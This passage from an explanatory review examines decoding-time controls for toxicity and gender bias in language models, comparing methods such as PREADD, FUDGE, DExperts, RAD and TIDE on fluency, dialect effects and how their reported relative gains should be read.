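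They tried values of the control strength α from 0 to 5, and the best value depended on the measure. They used the Hellinger distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to compare the next-word distributions for prompts that mention different groups. This distance was lowest at α = 3. StereoSet's stereotype score, which has a target of 50% like the CrowS-Pairs score, came closest to its target at α = 1. They chose α = 1 for all their experiments.

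The training data also shows that the idea of an "anti-stereotype" can be crude. The sentences come from Reddit, and the anti-stereotyped ones pair a group with an attribute usually associated with another group. One example breaks a stereotype about programmers but is still condescending, describing a woman who programs as "probably cute and really nice".

*Expert-Guided Extinction of Toxic Tokens for Debiased Generation* (2024) describes a related method that needs only biased text. It trains a single expert on a biased corpus and suppresses the words to which this expert assigns high probability. This avoids having to define an anti-stereotype, but according to the paper, a suitable biased corpus isn't always available.

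### Newer controls on instruction-tuned models

Two recent studies extend control during decoding to instruction-tuned models. Xia (2025), in *Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation*, worked with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each question had a stereotyped answer, an anti-stereotyped answer and a neutral or unrelated one. It also came with a piece of context that pushed the model towards the stereotype. Xia ran the model with and without this context and moved the logits from the first version towards the second:

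$$\text{new logit} = z_{\text{context}} - \gamma\,(z_{\text{context}} - z_{\text{no context}})$$

This formula is the same as PREADD's, except that it uses a deletion instead of an added line, and γ has the role of α. A second version, called Dynamic, weights each word's correction by how closely the word is related to the context.

With Dynamic at γ = 5, the share of stereotyped answers on StereoSet fell from 61.5% to 23.4% for Llama and from 63.2% to 19.3% for Qwen. StereoSet covers race and professions as well as gender. Winogender, a set of 720 pronoun questions, is the closest match to the pronoun test. On it, the share fell from 68.1% to 51.7%, a relative reduction of 24%, although Xia claims in the text a reduction of 62% to 70% on every dataset. The simpler version lowered the Winogender share to 54.3%.

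Two other results call for caution. Deleting the context gave only 18.5% stereotyped answers for Llama on StereoSet, fewer than Dynamic at this strength, so the method is useful only when the context contains something else the model needs. The simple formula at γ = 1 leaves only the logits without context, so it should give nearly the same result as deletion, but the paper lists 31.7%. The formula's only other step is to restrict the choice to the 20 most likely tokens, which seems unlikely to explain such a large difference when there are just three possible answers.

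Xia also treats a lower share of stereotyped answers as better, all the way down to zero. A model that always gave the anti-stereotyped answer would get a perfect score on this measure but would fail the CrowS-Pairs test badly.

*Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (Raheem, 2026) uses a judge instead of a second set of logits. The judge is GPT-4o-mini, instructed to rate each proposed word for fairness and fluency from 0 to 1. In the most successful version, the judge outputs an explanation of what is wrong with an unfair word, and the main model generates another. This requires only text access.

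This version raised GPT-4o-mini's average fairness rating from .52 to .92 on 100 English sentences with a missing word, which covered gender and seven other kinds of bias. The three small open models improved by similar amounts. In a free-writing test, GPT-4o-mini continued ten prompts for 20 words each, and its average rating rose from .46 to about .65.

The same judge guided the writing and graded it, and no people rated the results. Only three of the ten free-writing prompts were about gender. One stops just after the nurses "immediately looked to" a new lead surgeon. The uncontrolled model continued with "him" and got a fairness rating of .30, while continuations with "her" and one with "them" got 1.00.

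The prompt leaves the surgeon's gender open, so there is no clear reason for the judge to rate "her" as perfectly fair and "him" as mostly unfair. A control that follows this judge would learn to write "her" for every surgeon, and the pronoun test would count that as maximum bias. Rating texts one at a time cannot show whether a model is balanced.

### What open-ended tests add

The tests above mostly concern a person whose job or behaviour the text describes. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, examined whether a stereotype can affect a model's answer when the stereotype has nothing to do with the person. They collected 124 concepts with a gender association, such as a cosmetics store or a hardware store. Each prompt has a version in which somebody shops at the store and another in which they merely walk past it. The model states the person's likely gender in its own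 words, and the researchers compare its answers with those for a neutral prompt, such as somebody walking down the street.

The test covered nine models, including base and instruction-tuned versions of four open models. When the person only came across something associated with women, the share of "female" answers rose from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all concepts, incidental contact shifted the answers 73% as much as direct involvement did.

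The four base models showed the same pattern in their next-word probabilities. Direct involvement changed the log-odds of the stereotyped pronoun by an average of 0.81, and mere presence changed them by 0.66, which almost doubles the odds. The change from mere presence is slightly larger than the constant shift of 0.6 that matched PREADD's pronoun bias score, so an irrelevant detail in the scene can affect pronoun choice about as much as a control does.

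This complicates the pronoun test because every WinoBias sentence mentions two occupations. If mentioning a shop that somebody walks past can affect a pronoun, then so can mentioning a lawyer who thanks the nurse. The figure for each occupation may therefore partly reflect the other occupations in its sentences.

Chen and colleagues tested no controls, so it isn't known whether a prompt contrast would reduce this kind of bias. Xia's approach seems well suited because it compares the model's predictions with and without some context, but someone would first have to identify which detail to remove. The test prompts are short and artificial, and the neutral concepts shifted the pronouns slightly towards "she" too.

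Tests closer to real use can show biases that point in different directions. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) put language models in the role of a hiring manager. Most of the models rated women as more qualified and more hirable than men but recommended lower pay for women. Neither of the two prompt-based remedies in the study was effective. A general push in favour of women might narrow the gap in pay while widening the one in hiring, and a score based on only one of these decisions would miss the effect on the other.

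## What else changes when the control is applied

Toxicity and bias scores measure only the property that a control targets. The control can also make the text incoherent or off-topic, and it may affect some people's language more than others'.

### Turning up the strength

Pei and colleagues tested PREADD's fixed sentence at eight strengths on OPT-6.7B, using the 1,000 most toxic prompts and the pronoun test. For the toxic prompts, they also measured relevance, which is the similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and its continuation.

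| α | Toxicity | Perplexity | Relevance | Pronoun bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no control) | .375 | 62.9 | .272 | .201 |
| −0.5 | .329 | 61.0 | .256 | .179 |
| −1 | .299 | 69.1 | .250 | .157 |
| −1.5 | .272 | 74.0 | .242 | .149 |
| −2 | .274 | 83.3 | .232 | .150 |
| −2.5 | .253 | 82.3 | .229 | .153 |
| −3 | .236 | 96.6 | .218 | .158 |
| −4 | .230 | 139.0 | .208 | .164 |
| −5 | .213 | 198.4 | .202 | .164 |

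The first reductions in toxicity raise perplexity much less than later ones. Going from no control to α = −1 lowers toxicity by .076 and adds about 6 points of perplexity, while going from −3 to −5 lowers toxicity by only .023 and adds 102 points. Some of that last reduction may not be a real improvement, because a classifier is unlikely to flag garbled text as toxic. Even the pronoun bias score, which depends on a single word, gets worse when α falls below −1.5.

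Pei and colleagues also varied the control strength, α, when turning positive film reviews negative. The success rate peaked at 63.1% with α = 2 and fell to 41.3% with α = 4. They write that the text seems to break down mainly when the control pushes *towards* a line, as it does here. Yet perplexity rose to similar levels in both directions, reaching 194 at α = 5 for the reviews and 198 at α = −5 for toxicity. The breakdown may look worse for reviews because of the scoring, since garbled text doesn't count as negative but does count as non-toxic.

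At α = 1, PREADD is the same as plain prompting with the added line, so the two should have the same success rate on the reviews. But the rate is 41.2% in the strength comparison and 30.7% for the plain-prompting baseline. With 1,000 prompts, that gap is too large to be chance.

### Where the nonsense comes from

PREADD's tendency to boost very unlikely words grows quickly as the control gets stronger, because the method raises the ratio of a word's probabilities with and without the harmful line to the power α. Suppose "friend" has a probability of .40 without the harmful line and is half as likely after it, while a nonsensical word has a probability of .00001 and happens to be 20 times less likely after it. At α = −1, their weights are .80 and .0002. At α = −5, they are .40 × 2⁵ = 12.8 and .00001 × 20⁵ = 32, so the nonsensical word becomes more likely than "friend".

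A vocabulary contains tens of thousands of very unlikely words, and a few accidental ratios of this size are enough to disrupt a text. Truncating the list of candidate words before applying the control prevents this. Pei and colleagues recommend truncation but ran PREADD with pure sampling, which doesn't truncate the list, so their figures include the damage. On abusive prompts, truncation may remove harmless alternatives, because many of the most likely words may be insults.

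### Changing the subject

A model can avoid finishing an insult by changing the subject. One of Pei and colleagues' prompts is racist abuse of an ice-hockey player. The uncontrolled model continues with more abuse, while PREADD turns the sentence into a fan's remark about goals.

The relevance score exaggerates this drift on toxic prompts, because a rude continuation resembles a rude prompt. Plain prompting made the continuations of toxic prompts *more* toxic, and their relevance rose from .272 to .282. It also increased toxicity on random prompts, but relevance there fell from .301 to .294. Some of the drift is probably real, though, since PREADD also lowered relevance on random prompts, to .290.

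Human ratings also suggest that the text drifts in topic or style. Wang and Demberg's raters found text less coherent under RSA-Control. Coherence fell by almost the same amount under Self-Debiasing, to 4.41 out of 5, and by less under Toxification Reversal, to 4.56. Fluency didn't fall at all, so bad grammar probably doesn't explain the lower coherence.

Whether dropping the subject counts as success depends on the purpose of the text. It's a good result for a program that only has to continue whatever a stranger typed, and Pei and colleagues compare it to a chatbot's refusal. But someone who needs the model to deal with the abuse, such as a moderator writing a reply, is poorly served by it. *CMD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives mediation and conflict resolution as cases where ignoring a hostile message fails the user.

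Tang and colleagues propose replacing the toxic parts of a prompt with harmless wording of similar meaning, then having the model continue from the cleaned version. GPT2-XL, trained to do both steps, gave at least one toxic continuation for 17.0% of toxic prompts, down from 80.5%. Perplexity fell from 41.3 to 30.4, whereas DExperts raised it to 65.9 and GeDi to 200.1. Without training for the task, the best of three models found only 13% of the toxic passages. A mediator might also object that the cleaned version makes a quarrel seem milder than it was.

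Drift can occur without any abuse in the prompt. Kim and Cho (2023), in *GTA*, trained GPT-2 Small to write on 13 topics, including six emotions, and checked with classifiers whether the text matched its topic. Only 1.85% of the uncontrolled text was toxic. GeDi and DExperts removed nearly all of that and PPLM about two-thirds, but all three also affected the rest:

| Method | On topic, all 13 topics | On topic, emotions only | Perplexity |
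|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 71.7% | 63.0% | 7.9 |
| PPLM | 65.9% | 47.2% | 30.0 |
| GeDi | 68.2% | 56.3% | 7.9 |
| DExperts | 62.9% | 51.8% | 43.9 |

Kim and Cho trace the problem to the training labels. Each label covers a whole comment, so a control learns to avoid everything common in toxic comments, including words for ordinary anger or disappointment. GeDi's perplexity didn't change, so measuring fluency alone would not have revealed its effect on emotional text.

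This test didn't include prompt contrasts. They need no labels, but they too can penalise harmless words that become more likely after the harmful line. According to *UniDetox* (2025), plain prompting with a safety instruction made the generated text much less varied. The instruction reduced toxicity slightly on OPT-6.7B but failed to reduce it on Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B.

### Text by and about minority groups

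Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested whether detoxified models handle some people's language worse than others'. They applied four methods to GPT-2 Medium: DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and output filtering, which keeps the least toxic of ten continuations. Their test text included pairs of non-toxic tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in what they call White-Aligned English. They also collected 1,000 non-toxic tweets that mention a minority identity.

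Perplexity rose on all of this harmless text, but by different amounts. PPLM multiplied it by 2.1 on the white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mention minorities. With GeDi, the gap between dialects grew with the control strength. Perplexity on African American English was about three times that on white-aligned English for uncontrolled GPT-2, and almost 400 times at GeDi's strongest setting.

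A few words with almost no probability can make perplexity rise enormously, and GeDi pushes many words that low. The figure therefore doesn't mean the model's own writing became hundreds of times worse. At GeDi's recommended strength of 30, perplexity was nearly infinite, so Xu and colleagues used 0.3 for their main comparison.

They also had people compare 30-token continuations with those of uncontrolled GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. All four methods reduced toxicity, but text quality was consistently lower for prompts in African American English. The biggest drop was in staying on topic, where raters preferred GeDi only half as often for these prompts as for white-aligned ones. Speakers of the dialect are therefore more likely to get text that drifts off topic.

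Welbl and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web text with toxic documents removed. They measured loss, the logarithm of perplexity. A model trained on the unfiltered text had almost the same loss on Wikipedia sentences about actresses (3.414) and actors (3.412), but filtering raised the loss more for actresses. Among ethnic groups, filtering raised the loss most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the model trained on unfiltered text had predicted best. Filtering also raised the loss more for tweets in African American English than for white-aligned tweets, even though the loss for African American English was already higher (5.53 against 4.77).

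Average quality ratings hid these differences. Raters saw changes of at most 4% in how grammatical, comprehensible and consistent the generated text was.

A small difference in loss can also hide a large harm, as Welbl and colleagues show for filters that discard finished texts. If a filter accepts every possible text with a probability of at least ε, the loss on an *n*-token text can rise by no more than

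$$\frac{-\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

per token. A filter that let through only 1 in 100 texts about women would thus raise the loss on a 50-token text by at most 4.6/50, or .09.

Automatic scores can err in the opposite direction, by indicating harm that people don't see. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, Perspective scored at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of the tweets in African American English and 14% of the white-aligned tweets, even after filtering. Human raters found no clear difference, with average toxicity ratings of .02 and .04 and standard errors about as large.

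### Would prompt contrasts do the same?

Neither group tested a prompt contrast. Xu and colleagues expected prompts to produce the same kind of bias, but they attribute that bias to labelled data. Annotators who don't know African American English misread it as toxic, and many toxic comments are aimed at minorities, so a classifier learns to treat the dialect and the names of minority groups as signs of toxicity. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites an experiment in which annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its likely dialect.

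PREADD's fixed sentence uses no labels, so it avoids this route, but it could still pick up similar associations from the web text the model was trained on. The sentence warns of profanity and negative stereotypes, which might make informal spellings or the name of a minority more likely, and PREADD would then suppress them. The retrieved version is more exposed because its bank of toxic sentences was selected using Perspective's scores. Running PREADD on Xu and colleagues' paired tweets would test this directly.

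Newer research has mostly examined trained scorers. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during training. When they used rules to translate prompts and answers into African American English, the models' ratings matched the benchmark's preferences about 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of the models.

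All 17 reward models also scored the translated answers lower than the originals. But on pairs of texts written by people, 11 of the 17 tended to score the African American version higher, mostly by small amounts, so some of the apparent penalty may be for stilted translation. The result is still a concern for methods such as RAD, which steer each word with a reward model, though RAD's own reward model wasn't tested.

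Safety measures don't always make dialect differences worse. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version without its safeguards. The version without safeguards gave even simpler answers to prompts in African American English, with readability scores 11% higher, and its accuracy changed by only 1%. The comparison concerns safety training rather than control during decoding.

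### Reducing one bias and worsening another

In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) examined whether reducing one bias affects others. They applied four techniques to ten models, targeting gender, race, religion or profession each time, and then measured all four kinds of bias. Two of the techniques remove a "bias direction" from the model's internal state, one edits its weights, and one uses only prompting.

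Their main measure combines coherence and bias. Coherence is the percentage of StereoSet items where the model prefers a meaningful sentence to an unrelated one, and the stereotype score is the percentage where it prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype:

$$\text{combined score} = \text{coherence} \times \frac{\min(\text{stereotype score},\ 100 - \text{stereotype score})}{50}$$

The combined score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of the 160 experiments. Each experiment also gave scores for three untargeted biases, and 31.5% of these scores got significantly worse. Plain prompting lowered the stereotype score for the targeted bias in 45% of runs, slightly less than the 50% expected by chance.

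A worse combined score doesn't necessarily mean more bias. A model with a coherence of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 has a combined score of 72. If a control lowers those figures to 78 and 55, the combined score falls to 70.2 even though the model has become less stereotyped. Chand and colleagues also looked at the stereotype score alone and found that one stereotype often weakened while another strengthened. The figures for religion are especially imprecise because they rest on 78 items, so a single item moves the score by 1.3 points.

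Chand and colleagues suggest that models learn race, religion, gender and profession as overlapping ideas, so changing one disturbs the rest. The same could happen with a prompt contrast, but they didn't test one. Wang and Demberg measured nine kinds of bias under RSA-Control, but used a separate harmful line for each. Detecting spillover would require applying the gender line and measuring the other eight kinds of bias.

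### Milder and more selective control

Perhaps these costs arise only when the control is too strong or is applied to text that doesn't need it. PREADD's results partly support using weaker control. At α = −0.5, it achieves 60% of the toxicity reduction that it achieves at −1, and perplexity is no higher than without control. But most of the drop in relevance seen at −1 has already occurred.

Weakening the control may not be enough to protect dialects. Xu and colleagues found that the gap between groups grew with the strength of the control for every method where they could measure this, so a weaker control should do less harm. But the gap was already present in their main comparison, where GeDi ran at a hundredth of its recommended strength.

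The evidence for selective control is better. The union operator and RSA-Control's self-adjusting strength both apply it to prompt contrasts, and both usually gave a better balance between toxicity and perplexity. Kim and Cho add a gate to trained controls. A toxicity classifier scores the text with each proposed word, and the control acts only if the score passes a threshold. They report that this reduced toxicity about as much as constant control did, while preserving the quality of the text.

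The newest results come from activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's internal state. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) starts from methods that steer only when the text seems toxic, and further restricts which numbers in the internal state they change. A number changes only if its values reliably differ between toxic and harmless examples and its current value looks more like the toxic ones. Gemma-3 4B wrote toxic continuations 6.52% of the time without control. With a fixed limit on lost capability, an existing selective method lowered this to 3.52%, and adding the new restriction lowered it to 0.48%.

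Fereidouni and colleagues measured lost capability on Wikipedia sentences and exam questions. A selective control should do the least damage there, because such text rarely looks toxic. Tweets in African American English are a harder case. If the control is triggered by a classifier that mistakes the dialect for toxicity, it will switch on for the dialect but not for standard English. The average loss of capability would then fall, but the gap between groups would remain or even widen.

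The gate therefore needs to be less biased than the classifiers that caused the problem. *Causal ATE Mitigates Unintended Bias in Controlled Text Generation*, by Madhavan and Wadhawan, proposes replacing only one word in a sentence and measuring the change in the toxicity score, which shows whether the word itself makes the sentence toxic or merely tends to appear in toxic sentences. By that test, the name of a minority group should no longer count as evidence of abuse. The union operator needs no classifier, but it penalises every word that the harmful line makes more likely, and nobody has checked how many of those words belong to a dialect or name a group.

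## How to read the relative gains

Pei and colleagues say that PREADD beats both prompting and an auxiliary-model method "by 12% or more in relative gain" on the main measure of each of three tasks: reducing toxicity, reducing gender bias and reversing the sentiment of film reviews. The published scores only partly support this claim. A relative gain is an improvement divided by the baseline's score, so it depends on the baseline as well as the method.

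### One score, several percentages

On the 1,000 most toxic prompts, OPT-6.7B with PREADD's fixed sentence had a mean toxicity score of .299. The size of the gain depends on the comparison:

| Baseline | Baseline's score | Difference | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | .441 | .142 | 32% |
| No control | .375 | .076 | 20% |
| FUDGE | .355 | .056 | 16% |

The gain over FUDGE can also seem much larger if we compare how far each method lowered the uncontrolled model's score. PREADD lowered it by .076 and FUDGE by .020, so PREADD's reduction was nearly four times as large. Both descriptions of the gain are correct and refer to the same difference of .056.

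The relative gain in a success rate also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. When the task was to continue negative film reviews positively, PREADD succeeded 62.4% of the time and FUDGE 55.1%, which is 13% more successes or 16% fewer failures. The 13% is probably where "12% or more" comes from, since it is the smallest gain over FUDGE in the main results if the random toxicity prompts are left out.

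The 16% gain is also imprecise. It reflects a difference of .056, and the published p-value implies a standard error of about .012, so the 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 9% to 22%. PREADD is very likely better than FUDGE on these prompts, but a gain of at least 12% is less certain.

The control strength affects the gain even more. Pei and colleagues used α = −1 for the headline result but also published scores for other strengths. The gain over FUDGE would have been 7% at α = −0.5 and 40% at α = −5, though perplexity at α = −5 was about three times as high as at α = −1.

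### The prompts where the gain disappears

On random prompts, the fixed sentence scored 5% worse than FUDGE and the retrieved sentence 5% better, and neither difference was statistically significant. The methods may still differ, and the p-values again give a rough range for each difference. The fixed sentence could be from 6% better than FUDGE to 15% worse, which makes a 12% gain unlikely. The retrieved sentence could be from 17% better to 8% worse, which neither establishes nor rules out a 12% gain.

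The toxicity part of the claim therefore rests on the most toxic prompts. Even there, it depends on the version of PREADD and the model:

| Gain over FUDGE, most toxic prompts | Fixed sentence | Retrieved sentence |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 16% | 8% |
| GPT-J-6B | 8% | 18% |

Each version of PREADD exceeds 12% on one model but falls short of it on the other. Quoting the better version for each model gives PREADD an advantage, because FUDGE has only one version to quote.

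### Baselines that are easy to beat

Plain prompting made OPT-6.7B worse on both toxicity and gender bias. The uncontrolled model therefore scores better than plain prompting by 15% on the most toxic prompts, 24% on random prompts and 21% on gender bias, which would meet the 12% standard on both tasks.

The film reviews are a better test because the prompt helped there. Prompting raised the success rate for turning positive reviews negative from 16.8% to 30.7%, and PREADD reached 63.1%, a relative gain of 106% over prompting. The gain falls to 53% if the baseline is the 41.2% reported in the strength comparison for α = 1, which is also plain prompting.

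FUDGE is a weak baseline for a different reason. Pei and colleagues tried four learning rates when training its classifier, but only one strength of control. This is a more serious problem than the classifier's size. The classifier had 125 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as OPT-6.7B, but DExperts worked well with auxiliary models of about the same size, so size alone doesn't explain the weak result well.

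The PREADD paper tested eight values of the method's strength setting, α, on the test prompts. This probably didn't improve the toxicity result much, because the value used, α = −1, was far from the one with the lowest score. For turning reviews negative, the paper used α = 2, which had the highest success rate of the eight. At α = 1.5 the success rate was 54.3%, a relative gain of only 2% over FUDGE's 53.2%. It would be fairer to choose the strength on separate prompts and give FUDGE the same number of attempts.

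### Top-k sampling against pure sampling

FUDGE's restriction to the 100 most likely words lowered its perplexity, but the effect on toxicity could go either way.

Suppose the 100 most likely words hold 80% of the total probability. If insults in this group hold 10% of the total and insults outside it hold 1%, pure sampling picks an insult 11% of the time. Top-k sampling with k = 100 picks one 10/80 = 12.5% of the time, because the words it discards are mostly harmless. If insults instead hold 5% of the total inside the group and 3% outside, top-k sampling lowers the rate from 8% to about 6%.

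Abusive prompts probably resemble the first case, since more abuse is often the obvious continuation. If so, top-k sampling made FUDGE look worse than it was. Pei and colleagues could have checked this by running the uncontrolled model with sampling also limited to the 100 most likely words. If that run had scored .400, FUDGE's classifier would have lowered the score by .045, more than twice the published .020, whereas if it had scored .355, the classifier would have had no effect.

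Dekoninck and colleagues avoided the mismatch. Their classifier scores only the most likely words, and every other word gets the score of the text so far, so sampling can still choose from the whole vocabulary. With this change, FUDGE's perplexity was 4% to 9% higher than the uncontrolled model's on their three larger models. Top-k sampling therefore seems to explain the low figure in the original comparison.

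PREADD still had lower toxicity than this version of FUDGE, by 11% on Llama-2-13b, 14% on Pythia-12b and 21% on MPT-7b. These results support the 12% claim better than the original experiment does, because they come from a separate team using larger models. The evidence is still incomplete, since FUDGE again ran at a single strength and PREADD's perplexity was 33% higher than FUDGE's on Pythia and 12% higher on MPT. PREADD did better on both measures only on Llama.

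### Why the rankings conflict

PREADD, which contrasts prompts, usually beats FUDGE, which uses an auxiliary model. In Wang and Demberg's experiment, two other auxiliary-model methods, GeDi and DExperts, clearly beat the prompt contrasts. These results don't contradict each other, because that experiment didn't include PREADD and FUDGE's fixed-strength classifier doesn't represent all auxiliary models well.

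Nor did DExperts win by sacrificing fluency. These are the percentages of toxic continuations at each size of GPT-2, with perplexity in brackets:

| Model | DExperts | RSA-Control, stronger setting | Self-Debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 7.0% (45.5) | 14.1% (45.0) | 22.4% (41.2) |
| GPT2-medium | 8.1% (45.5) | 19.7% (44.1) | 28.5% (39.9) |
| GPT2-large | 9.8% (40.5) | 22.0% (42.5) | 27.8% (39.3) |
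| GPT2-XL | 8.3% (41.4) | 22.3% (42.2) | 24.9% (39.4) |

On GPT2-large, DExperts had 1.2 points higher perplexity than Self-Debiasing and 18 percentage points lower toxicity. Strengthening RSA-Control on the same model raised perplexity by about 4 points and reduced toxicity by less than 4 percentage points. At that rate, the difference in perplexity between DExperts and Self-Debiasing explains almost none of the toxicity gap.

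Wang and Demberg didn't tune the methods equally, though. They reduced DExperts' strength from 2.0 to 1.6 and GeDi's from 30 to 1 because the original settings produced unreadable text on these prompts, but they left Self-Debiasing at its original settings. Weakening a control should make the text more fluent but not less toxic, so these reductions can't explain why DExperts and GeDi produced so little toxic text. They may explain why DExperts' perplexity was so close to that of the prompt contrasts.

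The benefit of training in DExperts is less clear. Wang and Demberg built a classifier from its two auxiliary models, and it was about as accurate on finished continuations as GPT-2 with written descriptions, so the trained models do not seem to be better at recognising harmful text once it is complete. They may be better at judging single words, or they may change the word probabilities more during decoding. No experiment has separated these possibilities.

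In Saglam and Kalogerias's tests, which used a temperature of 0.1, DExperts lowered GPT-2 Large's expected maximum toxicity only from .591 to .527. The low temperature is probably the reason. Suppose the model is choosing between an insult and the highest-scoring harmless word, the insult's logit is 3 higher, and steering reduces that gap to 0.2. At temperature 1, the insult's probability falls from 95% to 55%. At temperature 0.1, it falls only from nearly 100% to 88%, because dividing the logits by 0.1 turns the gap of 0.2 into 2. RAD would avoid this problem, because at β = 50 it can shift the gap between two logits by 30 or more.

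DExperts' perplexity rose only from 4.13 to 4.18, so the control was hardly changing the text, which supports this explanation. But beam search also favours the most likely words, and DExperts had worked well with it in the earlier experiment, even at reduced strength, so low randomness can't be the full explanation. The two teams may have implemented the method differently, or beam search may help by comparing several partial texts. Running DExperts at both temperatures with the same code would be a simple test, but Saglam and Kalogerias repeated only RAD, SASA and their own method, TIDE, at temperature 1.0.

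They blame low temperature for the failure of SASA, not DExperts, and even for SASA the evidence is mixed. These are the reductions in expected maximum toxicity relative to no control, with both methods at β = 100:

| Model and method | Temperature 0.1, 3 continuations | Temperature 1.0, 25 continuations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, SASA | 2% | 51% |
| GPT-2 Large, RAD | 77% | 60% |
| Qwen3-4B, SASA | 3% | 5% |
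| Qwen3-4B, RAD | 62% | 18% |

SASA recovers at the higher temperature on GPT-2 but not on Qwen, so something besides temperature must be limiting it on Qwen. RAD becomes less effective on both models. The number of continuations also changed, so the table can't separate its effect from that of temperature. It does show that a relative gain measured under one set of conditions may overstate or understate the gain under another by a factor of several.

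### Comparing whole curves

Any method with a strength setting can produce a range of results, with lower toxicity usually costing some fluency. Here is RAD on Llama 3.1-8B with the challenging prompts, as measured by Saglam and Kalogerias:

| β | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Relative gain over no control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no control) | .572 | 3.5 | – |
| 10 | .425 | 3.7 | 26% |
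| 50 | .240 | 4.5 | 58% |
| 100 | .167 | 6.1 | 71% |
| 300 | .098 | 17.0 | 83% |
| 500 | .078 | 30.0 | 86% |

A paper that reported only β = 500 could advertise an 86% gain, but few people would want the text.

Plotting toxicity against perplexity for every steering strength gives a curve, and a fair comparison is between methods' toxicity at the same perplexity. On GPT-2 Large, TIDE had an expected maximum toxicity of .156 at a perplexity of 5.5. This toxicity is 25% lower than RAD's at β = 50, 2% lower than RAD's at β = 75, and 16% higher than RAD's at β = 100. The comparison at β = 50 is the fair one, because RAD's perplexity there was also 5.5.

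Two methods can be compared without a curve when one is better on both measures. In the same experiment, GeDi had a toxicity score of .297 at a perplexity of 7.5, and RAD at β = 100 scored .134 at 7.2, so RAD was better, at least with GeDi at its default strength. DeStein had slightly lower toxicity than RAD at β = 100 but higher perplexity, so those two points don't show which method is better.

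PREADD has a curve on OPT-6.7B, but FUDGE has only one point, and top-k sampling distorts its perplexity, so the published data aren't enough to tell which method produces less toxic text at equal fluency on that model.

Perplexity is an imperfect measure of fluency because repetitive text also scores well. The score also depends on the reference model used to compute it. When Saglam and Kalogerias scored each model's text with a larger model from the same family, Llama 3.1-8B looked more fluent than Qwen3-4B (3.54 against 4.28). When Qwen3-14B scored both, the order reversed (4.46 against 4.09). Comparing several control methods on one model with one reference model avoids this particular problem.

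### Comparing at equal cost

A user could generate two ordinary continuations with the computation PREADD needs for one, and keep the less toxic of the two. Pei and colleagues didn't test this baseline, which might be hard to beat. Their human raters judged 56% of uncontrolled continuations toxic. If two continuations of the same prompt were independent and the user could judge toxicity perfectly, both would be toxic only 31% of the time (.56 × .56), compared with 43.8% for PREADD.

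Real continuations aren't independent, since some prompts lead to abuse nearly every time, and real judges make mistakes. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from Wang and Demberg's comparison of steering with selection. One continuation from RSA-Control was about as good as the least toxic of 20 ordinary ones, or the one a trained classifier chose as the best of 50. With GPT-2 Large as the main model, RSA-Control takes roughly as much computation as generating two ordinary continuations, so steering was far more efficient than selection. However, they generated the candidates with a form of beam search, which tends to produce similar texts, so selection might do better with pure sampling.

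Equal budgets would also change the comparison with auxiliary models, because with a very large main model, DExperts could generate nearly two continuations for every one from PREADD.

The same question applies to TIDE. At temperature 1.0, each round of its search takes 72 trial continuations, and it averaged 2.2 rounds on GPT-2 Large, or about 160 trials. With TIDE, no prompt led to a toxic continuation. But even if 95% of a prompt's ordinary continuations were toxic, 160 independent draws would include a harmless one 99.97% of the time, and Perspective's scores could identify it. Saglam and Kalogerias didn't compare TIDE with this method, which is much simpler and uses the same scorer.

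### When the guide is also the grader

TIDE stops searching at a Perspective score of 0.5, the same threshold its results use to separate toxic from non-toxic continuations. A toxic share near zero therefore mostly shows that the search reached that threshold. The search could also have reached it with text that Perspective wrongly scores as non-toxic, such as insults it fails to detect.

This is why Saglam and Kalogerias's check with Detoxify matters. For each model, they chose the RAD setting with the perplexity closest to TIDE's. These are TIDE's relative gains over RAD in expected maximum toxicity on three of their models:

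| Model | Scored by Perspective | Scored by Detoxify |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 25% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 5% | 3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48% | 62% |

Under Detoxify, TIDE's advantage shrank on two models and grew on the third. It should have vanished if TIDE had only exploited Perspective, so at least some of the improvement is real. The large drop on GPT-2 may mean that TIDE was partly exploiting Perspective, or that Detoxify favours RAD, since both were trained on comments from Jigsaw's competitions. Human ratings would help to settle this, but Saglam and Kalogerias collected none.

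Training a classifier on Perspective scores doesn't guarantee success either, even when Perspective also grades the output. In Pei and colleagues' experiment, FUDGE's toxicity classifier learned from scores from an older version of Perspective, but FUDGE did little to reduce toxicity on the most toxic prompts.

### What a fair comparison should report

- The actual scores for every method and for the uncontrolled model, with their uncertainty, so that readers can work out any relative gain themselves.
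- Results on ordinary prompts as well as on prompts selected for toxicity.
- The same sampling method and temperature for every method, including the uncontrolled model.
- Several strengths for each method and several wordings for plain prompting, with the final choice made on separate prompts.
- Toxicity at matched perplexity, with the same reference model throughout.
- The computation each method used, and how well ordinary generation does when it can spend the same amount on extra continuations.
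- Scores from a second scorer that had no part in training or guiding any of the methods, and ratings from people who don't know which method wrote each text.
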